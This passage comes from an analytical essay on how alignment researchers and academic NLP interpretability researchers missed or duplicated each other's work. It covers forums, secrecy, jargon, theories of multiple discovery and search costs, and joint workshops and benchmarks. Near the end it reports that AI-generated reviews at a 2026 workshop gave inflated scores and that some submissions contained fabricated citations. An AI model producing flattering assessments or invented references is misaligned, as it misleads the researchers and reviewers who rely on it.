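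Lee Sharkey, who had helped introduce sparse autoencoders to alignment research, questioned how much time the missed reading had wasted. Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that MI had inherited its basic ideas from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older school of research on neural networks. In a comment on the post, he thought that more familiarity with these fields might have saved MI researchers some time, but not a huge amount. He was well placed to judge this, although he was assessing his own community.

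Sharkey had named a 2013 paper by the neuroscientists Sussillo and Barak as an example of relevant work that people may have overlooked. Adam Shai replied in the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the paper's method applies only to recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, and probably could not have worked on the image networks that interpretability researchers were studying. Sharkey accepted this. The paper may therefore have gone uncited because it was of little use, which citation counts would not show.

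Another, less forgiving commenter asked why mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly ignored work on explainable AI, when their methods kept failing in ways that had already discredited older explanation methods. The commenter was not surprised by the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders.

Academics were also missing from the forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that MI researchers may have read this absence as lack of interest, when many NLP researchers had never heard of the discussions. Others had heard of alignment and kept away. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed it as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Sharkey was surprised that so few neuroscientists had tried to explain large artificial networks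 when their methods suited the task.

One reader of McLean's interviews described the alignment community's inwardness as in part "a trauma response" to being ignored by the scientific establishment from 2003 to 2023. This overstates the neglect, since Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academics in AI, founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016. But it reasonably describes how the period felt to people without such a position. People who expect academics to dismiss them also have less reason to read academic work.

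### Why academics missed the forum posts

These accounts suggest several plausible causes, but nobody has measured how much any of them mattered, and most would explain neglect in only one direction. For instance, publishing on forums made alignment work hard for academics to find but did nothing to stop alignment researchers from reading academic papers.

People who publish on forums usually give speed as a reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers. But academics in machine learning are also impatient with peer review, and they post preprints to get around the delay. Adam Gleave, who founded the research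 organisation FAR.AI, said that most people have already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. The need for speed is a reason to skip peer review, but it doesn't explain why so much alignment research never became a paper.

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) described asking alignment researchers outside universities about this. They said they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy to learn. Transformer later presented these as the reasons such researchers tend to give. But Krueger's account is a self-described "stylized" summary of a few conversations from the year before it was published, so it offers limited support for that generalization.

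Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing works like a moat, because newcomers have to approach the people already in the area, and no better-qualified rival comes along to make those people's work obsolete. A commenter found this implausible, since anyone can read a forum post for free while many journals charge for access. The commenter thought it more likely that writing papers wasn't worth the trouble, or that people exaggerated the trouble because they found the process boring. Krueger replied that the moat could be unintentional.

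Other comments on *Publish or perish* suggest that the posts were hard to read even though they were free. One commenter, a machine learning researcher with an academic background, often found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers. Another had shown forum posts to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author, or that the post had too little mathematics and code for them even to call it wrong.

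Converting a forum post into a paper did not always help. Some forum writers reported that moderators at the preprint server arXiv had rejected their converted posts. Others found similar submissions that arXiv had accepted, and writers who had rewritten their posts as proper papers did not have this problem.

Forum writers also lost a chance to hear from reviewers about earlier work. One commenter warned that it is easy to feel you are making progress on something a reviewer would quickly recognise as a duplicate. Reviewers can catch such duplicates, but they also miss earlier work, such as the bicycle experiment that the 2022 paper on reward hacking left out.

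A neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong considered it far superior to a journal, because experts who would have discussed a paper in private discussed posts there in public. Academic papers can also go unread. Another commenter, who worked on alignment and neuroscience, had written to academics after reading their papers closely, and some replied that he might be the first person to read their work closely apart from their collaborators and reviewers.

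### Fear of speeding up AI

Some alignment researchers were also reluctant to publish because they worried that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful ones. A few wanted results to circulate only among trusted colleagues.

Another forum user objected to secrecy with a rough calculation. Suppose ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on making it safe, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would grow by only 10%. If secrecy made safety researchers half as productive, safety work would fall by 50%. The calculation treats all research as equally important, so it would not persuade someone who fears that a single insight could speed up the whole field. It does show that secrecy has to prevent a great deal of harm to justify the loss of safety research.

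In McLean's interviews, Ajeya Cotra criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, for being too secretive. Researchers who hide their results get little feedback from people with other perspectives, so they are less likely to learn that someone else has already found the same thing. But secrecy cannot explain most cases of overlap, because the posts on superposition, causal scrubbing and simulators were all public.

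### How newcomers learned the field

Alignment researchers' neglect of academic work probably has more to do with training. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many mechanistic interpretability researchers entered the field from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they had become convinced that language models could threaten human survival. Doctoral students in NLP learn which papers matter from their advisers and from reviewers at the ACL conferences, while newcomers on fellowships learn this from mentors, who may have entered the field the same way.

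The field also grew so quickly that newcomers had few older colleagues to rely on. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years. Hiring through personal contacts may have kept the circle small despite this growth. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

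According to Casper, people in the community often advised junior researchers to start on projects rather than spend much time on the literature. The advice is sensible up to a point, because there is too much to read and people learn research by doing it. But a beginner who follows it depends on someone else to notice that the project resembles earlier work. Casper did not say who gave the advice, and we have no way of knowing how many people followed it.

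The guides that newcomers used are better evidence, because anyone can check them. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular mechanistic interpretability tutorials often start their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A reader who relied on these tutorials would have missed the checks that NLP researchers had already developed for probes, as well as the first uses of activation patching in NLP.

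A guide's late starting date does not prove that its readers knew nothing of earlier work. Some will have come across it elsewhere, and nobody has surveyed them. One commenter on McLean's interviews, who already had opinions about years of alignment research, wrote that he "did not really understand how research worked" until he attended ICML. He had come to think that preparing work for publication often improves it, partly because authors have to explain their ideas in terms other people understand.

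### Venues, money and credit

When MI researchers turned to academic venues, they chose general machine learning conferences or started their own workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe name the ACL's preprint policy as one reason that deterred these researchers from ACL venues. Until 2024, the policy barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. This was a serious obstacle for people used to publishing immediately and discussing results in public.

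The policy can explain why MI researchers did not submit to NLP conferences, but it does little to explain why they did not read the proceedings, which are free online. Not submitting may still have led them to read less NLP work, because NLP specialists did not review their papers or meet them at conferences. Comparing MI submissions before and after 2024 would give some idea of how much the policy mattered.

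Separate funding also made it easier for the two communities to stay apart. Researchers who depend on government grants have to convince reviewers from established fields, while alignment researchers could apply to donors who already shared their concerns. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, it has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

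Hendrycks blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He is not a neutral observer, since he directs the Center for AI Safety and favours a different approach to interpretability. Funding has also drawn the communities together. Some of it goes to universities, and NLP researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label partly because it might help them get grants.

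Academics have reasons to play down earlier work. They build careers on new results, and a researcher who describes a method as an old one applied to a new setting risks rejection. Navaie lists novelty and rapid publication among the standard incentives in AI research, and finds weak incentives for negative results and criticism. In the discussion of Krueger's post, a forum writer complained that academics make their results sound misleadingly original, follow fashions and split their findings into too many papers.

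This would explain why academics coin new names for old ideas even within their own field, as they did several times with shortcut learning. It applies less directly to forum writers, who do not have to satisfy conference reviewers, although they too gain status from ideas that seem new. Another commenter pointed out that an idea that appears only on LessWrong earns fewer citations than one in a paper and is easier to use without giving credit. Forum writers therefore had something to gain from the academic system, but many did not want it or did not think it worth the effort.

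### Searching under the wrong name

Even a careful researcher can miss earlier work that uses different terms. Someone who searches for "superposition" will not find papers on disentanglement unless those papers use both terms, and has no reason to search for "disentanglement" without already knowing that the two are connected. Unlike most of the other causes, this one affects both communities equally.

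Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had trouble finding papers on mechanistic interpretability when they searched academic databases for their review. Some relevant papers never used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", because their authors did not know it or had worked on methods such as probing before anyone called them mechanistic. Searching for the phrase also returned papers that had nothing to do with neural networks, since biologists, physicists and engineers study mechanisms too. Adding "neural networks" to the search removed many of these but also excluded more of the relevant papers.

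Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for the phrase "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" found only 23 from 2024, although mechanistic interpretability was by then one of the most popular topics in alignment research. The researchers note that much of this work had appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases do not cover. Their search comes closest to measuring any of these causes, but it measures only what can be found in a database, and alignment researchers may have looked for papers in other ways.

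Literature reviews can pass such gaps on to their readers. *AI Safety for Everyone* covers only peer-reviewed research, so it leaves out preprints, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It acknowledges this and calls for a study that includes them. An academic who relied on it would miss work posted on the forums, much as a newcomer who relied on a mechanistic interpretability guide would miss NLP research from before 2021.

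Some newer reviews cover both literatures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, credits researchers in NLP and representation learning with developing probes and other widely used methods, and acknowledges that these methods can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis. It covers them alongside mechanistic interpretability, so readers can learn the vocabulary of both fields before searching the literature.

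## When repeating a discovery is wasteful and when it helps

Researchers could have found more of the earlier work by searching better, but whether the search would have been worthwhile depends on how much effort repeating the work takes and what the repetition adds. Sharkey guessed that wider reading would have saved interpretability researchers only a little time. Other forum writers have gone further and defended repetition as a normal part of scientific progress.

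### Restating what is already known

When someone complained that LessWrong bloggers kept rediscovering famous philosophers' ideas and pretending to have had them first, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi replied that restating a known idea has often moved science forward. Shimi's main example was classical mechanics, which Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton rewrote without changing Newton's predictions. Physicists later relied on the new versions to develop quantum mechanics.

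A pendulum shows what a new formulation can do. To apply Newton's laws directly, we need every force on the weight, including the pull of the rod, which changes throughout the swing. Lagrange's method needs only the difference between the kinetic and the potential energy. For a rod of length l, a weight of mass m and an angle θ from the vertical, that is

L = ½ m l² θ̇² + m g l cos θ

where θ̇ is the rate at which the angle changes and g is the strength of gravity. The equation of motion then follows from one general rule:

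d/dt (∂L/∂θ̇) = ∂L/∂θ, which gives l θ̈ = −g sin θ

Newton's laws lead to the same equation, but here we never need the rod's pull. The rule also reveals conservation laws that are hard to see in Newton's version. If L does not depend on some coordinate, the right-hand side is zero, so the quantity in brackets never changes.

That law already followed from Newton's theory. Shimi argues that nobody sees everything that follows from what they know, or learns everything they could from their data, so a new formulation works as a shortcut to consequences people had missed. The benefit can take a long time to appear. One reader pointed out that the version of the action principle physicists now use dates from 1834, two decades after Lagrange died.

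Lagrange, however, knew Newton's mechanics thoroughly. His example supports reframing by people who have mastered the older idea, but is little evidence about people who have never heard of it. The same limit applies to the best case of reframing in alignment research, the use of regret-based training against goal misgeneralization, because it came from people who knew the academic method.

A critic of Casper's posts on interpretability responded with Shimi's argument, and added that working something out yourself teaches you how to do it, which reading the answer does not. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but he thought it could also do harm, and that the argument did not support doing redundant work in isolation. His example of harm was superposition, though people dispute how much of that work repeated earlier research.

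Readers of Shimi's post suggested a condition that both sides could probably accept: anyone who notices that a new idea matches an old one should point it out, to help, not to accuse. The link lets people who know the older version understand the new one quickly, and lets everyone else decide whether the post is worth their time. One reader described a yeshiva, a school for studying Jewish religious texts, where students celebrated whenever one of them rediscovered an earlier writer's argument. They celebrated more the older the writer was, but the custom only works if someone recognises the argument.

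### How often scientists make the same discovery

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that this makes discoveries by only one person, rather than multiples, the exception that needs explaining. Henry Cavendish, for instance, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

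Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, disputed the idea that duplication is simply waste. Funders who support only one group per problem assume that this group will succeed. If each group instead has a 30% chance of solving a problem within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30% with one group, 51% with two and 66% with three. The second group adds 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the tenth only about 1. Merton thought there must be a best amount of duplication, beyond which another group would not noticeably raise the chance of success, but admitted that he could not yet calculate it. He also thought duplication was more likely to be wasteful on routine problems, which any competent scientist would solve, than on basic ones.

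This argument supports letting several groups work on an unsolved problem, but most of the alleged rediscoveries in alignment research came after someone had published an answer. Merton's other argument fits them better. Publishing a discovery isn't enough to make it part of science, because other scientists may not notice it, and a second discovery gives them another chance to. The 2020 papers, for example, had not reached newcomers who first learned about activation patching from Nanda's guide.

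A repeat can also confirm a result, though Merton cautioned that people have sometimes made the same mistake independently. Researchers may also be less independent than they think, because scientists forget what they have read. The chemist Joseph Priestley wrote that he had more than once performed experiments whose results he had already published. If a second researcher half-remembers the first one's paper, their agreement is weaker evidence.

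The study of multiple discoveries, Merton's own subject, shows how repetition can fail to help. Observers had been pointing out such discoveries for at least a century and a half, and in 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them. Yet the theory hardly developed, as if "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". Merton blamed this mainly on scientists' embarrassment about quarrels over priority. Such quarrels used to be very common, and the complaints from NLP researchers in 2023 were mild by comparison. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples and found a strenuous dispute over 92% of those from before 1700, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century.

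We cannot work out how common independent discovery is from lists of discoveries that more than one person made, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 | 1.2% said someone had already anticipated their current project, which implies about 2.5% over a whole project |
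| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | For 2.9% of proteins, separate teams had independently done closely related work |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% of the new technical terms that lasted appeared in more than one paper in their first year, probably an overestimate of independent discovery |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful applications |

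If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays constant at 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years. This makes Merton's hypothesis look too strong for ordinary findings. Clancy warns that the yearly chance may change over time, and thinks independent discovery is more common when people can tell that an idea will be important.

These rates mostly describe scientists who could read each other's work and had good reason to avoid repeating it. Wars offer a closer comparison to two communities that do not read each other. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that during the First World War the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike with each year of the war. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians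 likewise developed different specialities. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

Separated research groups seem to diverge more than they duplicate each other's work. Interpretability may be an exception because both communities were studying the same few language models, and there are few ways to manipulate an activation. In other areas, missing useful results from the other group may be a bigger problem than duplicating them.

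### Findings that nobody put together

Published results can together imply a conclusion that nobody has published. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, review ten years of research on such cases in medicine. Suppose one group of papers reports that A affects B, and another reports that B affects C. Anyone who read both groups could suspect that A affects C. But if the two groups never cite each other, and no third paper cites them together, quite possibly nobody has read both.

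Don Swanson published the first example in 1986. Twenty-five articles showed that fish oil changes the blood in ways such as making it less viscous. Another 34 articles discussed how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had suggested in print.

A clinical trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), soon tested the idea by randomly assigning 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's did not come with another disease.

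In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson presented an early report of this trial as support for his method. The trial does support his inference, though it was small, with 32 patients. It is less clear whether his paper prompted the trial. The rationale given in the trial report is how these fatty acids affect blood vessels when the blood supply is low, so the doctors may have had the idea independently, which would make fish oil for Raynaud's a multiple discovery itself.

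Swanson and Smalheiser describe six more examples. In 1988 Swanson found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. More than 12 groups of medical researchers later reported either that migraine patients were deficient in magnesium or that patients improved when they took it. In two of the seven examples, the literatures cited each other but had still missed a particular connection, so citations between two fields don't guarantee that anyone has combined their results.

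A search for duplicated work would have missed these cases because nobody in them repeated any. Similar gaps exist around alignment research. For example, one reward-model benchmark was developed without trying a translation metric, and contrast-consistent search was tested without a probe control that might have exposed its weakness.

Swanson and Smalheiser also built software to look for such connections. It took the titles of the papers on A and on C, removed about 5,000 uninformative words and listed the words the two sets still had in common. A person with medical training then judged which of the shared words mattered. The method depends on both literatures using the same term for B. Doctors who study fish oil and those who study Raynaud's both write "blood viscosity", but papers on superposition and disentanglement may have no such term in common.

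### What jargon does to a paper's readership

Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, compared the proportion of jargon in the titles and abstracts of 21,486 articles about caves with the number of citations each article received. Articles with more jargon had significantly fewer citations.

Cave research resembles interpretability in that it attracts people from many fields, who bring their own terms. According to the news report *Jargon in Science*, these people include anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists.

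The title of Martínez and Mammola's paper says that terminology "reduces" citations, but their data show only that papers with more jargon tend to have fewer citations. A paper about a single species of cave beetle probably has more jargon than a survey of cave ecosystems, and it would interest fewer readers even if it were written plainly. To separate the effect of jargon from that of subject, researchers would need to compare texts that differ in wording but not in subject, perhaps by testing two versions of the same abstract on readers.

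Citations from outside a paper's own community matter more here than its total citations. A new term can help a paper inside that community while hiding it from everyone else, and "mechanistic interpretability" seems to have done both. A later analysis of many fields found a similar pattern. Papers with more jargon had more citations in some fields and fewer in others, but jargon nearly always went with less impact outside the field.

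### When a group learns more by sharing less

Some philosophers have argued that poor communication can help science. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment's success rate is well known, and using it provides no information about the new one. Each researcher tests the new treatment only if their degree of belief that it is better is above 0.5.

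Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers who test it have bad luck and get results that count slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four researchers see both results, Bayes' rule changes a belief b to

b × 0.4² / (b × 0.4² + (1 − b) × 0.6²)

| Researcher | Belief before | Treatment used | Belief after seeing both results |
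|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

Every belief is now below 0.5, so all four use the old treatment. No new evidence will arrive, so the group has lost the better treatment for good. If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to about 0.56. She would have kept testing and might have found that the first results were misleading.

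Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, running each arrangement 10,000 times. When everyone saw everyone's results, the group decided much faster but settled on the better option less often than when the researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable.

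But even the sparse networks were connected. In four of the five most reliable six-member networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two, but while the link remained, a good result could eventually reach everyone. Zollman recommends limiting information only where this does not disconnect the network. Two communities that never read each other's work are disconnected, so the model does not support their separation.

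The benefit also shrinks as the old and new options become easier to tell apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, raising the new option's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than 2 percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage.

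Larger groups also had less to gain from sparse communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, a delay few people would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is difficult because the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equal. They never saw the ring do worse in this model. In a different model, full communication was better if researchers tried the option they considered inferior often enough. This suggests that a community can address the problem more directly by keeping some people working on an unpopular option, or by demanding more data before giving it up, while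 still sharing all its results.

Whatever keeps a community's approaches diverse can also delay its agreement on a successful theory, according to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* A later survey of this research, Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), calls the relation between network structure and belief "quite complex". *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) says that such models assume that one approach is objectively best and that scientists with the same evidence will agree on its value. Interpretability researchers do not always agree in this way, as their dispute over the value of sparse autoencoders shows.

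It is hard to say whether alignment research falls within the narrow range where sparse communication helps. Some of its questions are difficult, but the field now has far more than ten researchers. The benefit in Zollman's model also depends on groups continuing to pursue different options, and a community that unknowingly repeats its neighbour's work is not doing that. Casper complained that interpretability researchers in the alignment community talked mostly to one another and made similar bets. This describes a tightly connected cluster, the arrangement that can do worse in Zollman's model, cut off from outsiders who might have corrected it.

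### What a literature search is worth

A simple calculation shows why sensible people may not look for earlier work. The numbers are illustrative and not estimates from any study. Let c be the cost of a project, p the chance that somebody has already done it, and d the chance that a search would find the earlier work if it exists. Let v be the value of repeating the work independently, as a check on the first result. A successful search saves c but gives up v, so a search that costs s pays for itself if

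s < p · d · (c − v)

In a hypothetical case, a project takes 12 weeks, there is a 40% chance that earlier work exists, and repeating that work is worth 4 weeks. Searching for earlier work takes one week.

| Chance of finding the earlier work (d) | Expected saving | Does a one-week search pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 8 = 2.56 weeks | Yes |
| 0.31 | 0.4 × 0.31 × 8 ≈ 1 week | It breaks even |
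| 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.32 weeks | No |

A researcher who shares a vocabulary with the earlier authors might find their work easily. One who knows the idea only under another name might have so little chance of finding it that searching isn't worth the time, even though the earlier work is just as likely to exist. If everyone in a community skips the search for this reason, its members seldom learn the other community's terms, and the next person who considers searching has no better chance of success. Separate vocabularies can therefore keep two literatures apart even when no one is lazy or arrogant.

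The result depends heavily on v, the value of a repeat. Alignment research has little replication, so a repeat could be worth more than 4 weeks. If it were worth 10, even a search with an 80% chance of success would save only 0.64 weeks and would not be worth making. But a repeat checks the earlier result only if somebody notices that the two match. If somebody notices a quarter of the time, a check worth 4 weeks is worth 1 week on average, and the saving in the first row rises to 3.52 weeks. Pointing out the earlier work therefore gives a repeat much of its value, even after the project is finished, which is a practical reason for the condition that Shimi's readers proposed.

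The formula also counts only what the searcher gains. When one researcher finds the connection and mentions it in a paper, later readers don't have to find it themselves, and some may avoid a mistake already known in the other field. In the last row of the table, the search would be worthwhile for the community if finding the earlier work saved other people more than 17 weeks in total. People tend to do too little of this kind of work when they have to do all of it themselves and others share the benefit.

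AI tools could change both sides of the formula. A language model can search for papers that match a description in meaning, whereas older software such as Swanson and Smalheiser's relied on shared words. In October 2025, for example, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that a public database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions still listed as open. This shows that such a search can find work that knowledgeable people missed, but it does not give a value for d, because nobody knows how many other solutions the model failed to find. Mathematics is also easier to search, because an Erdős problem has an exact statement that a solution must match, whereas "goal misgeneralization" and "shortcut learning" overlap only in part.

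The fall in s may matter more than any rise in d. If a search takes half a day instead of a week, it costs 0.1 weeks, and the unreliable search in the last row becomes worthwhile because it saves 0.32 weeks. The half day has to include time spent reading irrelevant papers. To measure d, researchers could start with pairs of works that specialists agree make the same claim. They could then describe one work from each pair to the tool, using the terms of that work's own community, and count how often the tool returns the other.

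## Workshops, benchmarks and joint papers that tried to reconnect the communities

Since 2023, interpretability researchers from both communities have organised meetings, written surveys together and built a shared benchmark. This contact lets them ask about each other's vocabulary instead of guessing it. Some prominent documents now credit older work better than before, but nobody has measured whether researchers in general read more widely as a result of these efforts.

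### Meetings

In 2023, NLP researchers complained publicly about the split between their field and mechanistic interpretability (MI). According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the organisers of that December's BlackboxNLP workshop invited MI researchers to join a panel, which discussed the divide. Neel Nanda conceded that MI researchers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but not to the specialised NLP venues that shared their aims.

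There was already some overlap between the communities. The proceedings of the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, list a talk on the morning of the panel about a paper by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. They also list mechanistic interpretability as a workshop topic, so the NLP side had adopted the label before the panel met.

MI researchers held their own workshop at ICML in July 2024. The Alignment Forum announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), described it as the first academic workshop on the subject, although BlackboxNLP had accepted papers on it the year before. The organisers did want to bring industry and academia together, and wrote on the website of the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) that the two seemed to pursue separate threads with slightly different notation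 and terminology. Saphra sat on the panel, and the speakers included Chris Olah and David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University. In the call for papers, the organisers asked where MI adds value in a fair comparison with linear probes or fine-tuning.

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, NEMI, also began in 2024. The NEMI (2024) programme lists Yonatan Belinkov, who had complained about the MI community's reading, on a panel with Wattenberg and the NLP researcher Byron Wallace. An earlier panel on AI safety included David Krueger. Of the 21 posters, 20 had a presenter from a university, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Judging by the posters, NEMI did more to bring academics to the subject than to bring company researchers to academia.

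By NEMI's third edition in 2026, its organisers listed probing and feature attribution among the topics. Feature attribution includes saliency maps, which Olah had originally meant the word "mechanistic" to exclude. Saphra was on the senior programme committee.

Researchers from each side have also published at the other's workshops. Belinkov co-wrote one of the ICML 2024 workshop's papers, on measuring how faithfully a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind co-wrote a BlackboxNLP paper the same year on a faster way to find circuits. We can't tell whether the 2023 panel encouraged this, particularly since the ACL also relaxed its preprint policy in 2024.

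### What the submission numbers measure

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew from 143 in 2024 to 320 at NeurIPS in 2025 and 801 at ICML in 2026, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). The 2025 edition drew over 600 people (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

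This growth doesn't show that the communities have merged. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, accounting for roughly 180 of the 658 additional papers. According to an automatic detector, these papers tended to contain more AI-generated text than average. The venue had room for only about 200 posters in 2026, so the organisers accepted other papers as virtual posters, whose authors had less chance of meeting other researchers.

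AI-written submissions also make citations less reliable as evidence that someone read the cited work, because an AI tool may have found even the genuine references. The programme chairs screened every bibliography for invented references and rejected 59 submissions before review for serious citation fabrication or incomprehensible abstracts.

Peer review has the same problem. One argument for moving from forums to academic venues was that reviewers might recognise earlier work. In 2026, however, the detector flagged the whole text of 17% of the workshop's reviews as AI-generated. Among 24 heavily AI-generated papers that received both kinds of review, the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average than the human ones. Arditi and colleagues did not test which kind was better at spotting duplicated work. AI reviewers might know more of the older literature than human ones,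 but their higher scores are some reason to doubt that they would catch more duplicates.

### Joint surveys

The 2022 survey *Toward Transparent AI*, by Räuker, Casper and others, connected the literatures mainly by covering a broad range of research, most of it from outside the AI safety community.

A later survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), combined the views of 29 authors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities. Nine worked at universities, including Casper, Bau and Mor Geva, a language model researcher at Tel Aviv University. Apollo Research, an alignment organisation, compiled the survey for the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

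The survey acknowledges more prior work than *Zoom In*, the first Circuits article, did. Sharkey and colleagues credit a 2015 study of artificial networks and a 2007 study of biological ones with the observation that single neurons respond to several things. They connect both to Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 argument that a network's representations need not line up with its neurons. They also discuss networks designed to be interpretable, which Casper had accused the community of neglecting, and warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

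Their short history of the field is less balanced. It begins with models that are interpretable by design, then covers methods that explain single decisions, and then mechanistic interpretability, where both of its early examples are studies of image networks. It lists probes under "more recent work", although NLP researchers had been training them since 2016. A newcomer reading only this history would still get the impression that the study of language models' internals came from computer vision.

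### A common test

Surveys can describe two methods together without showing which works better. Papers on circuits often used different tasks, inputs and measures of success, so their scores were not comparable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to fix this. Of the paper's 23 authors, 19 were at universities and none was at a large AI company.

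In one task from the MIB benchmark, a network must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To find which parts of the network produce this answer, researchers patch in activations from a changed version of the sentence, called a counterfactual input. Replacing a name with a random one tests whether the network prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. Two papers could use the same sentences but study different abilities, so MIB fixes the counterfactual input for every example.

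The first part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a network by importance. The testers keep the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, C, and patch the rest. They then measure how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one. If m is that preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. If the full network scores 3, the fully patched one −1 and the circuit 1, then f = 2/4 = 0.5, and the circuit has recovered half of the behaviour.

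Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims, and MIB gives each its own score. One score averages f over circuits of many sizes, so it rewards methods that find whatever helps the network do the task. The other averages the distance between f and 1, so it rewards methods whose circuits behave like the whole network, including its mistakes. Suppose two methods have the same f at every circuit size:

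| Method | f at every size | Average f (higher is better) | Average distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Method B finds the parts of the network that help its performance and leaves out those that hurt it. It does better on the first score, but method A better describes what the network does. A paper that used only the first score and one that used only the second could reach opposite conclusions about the same methods.

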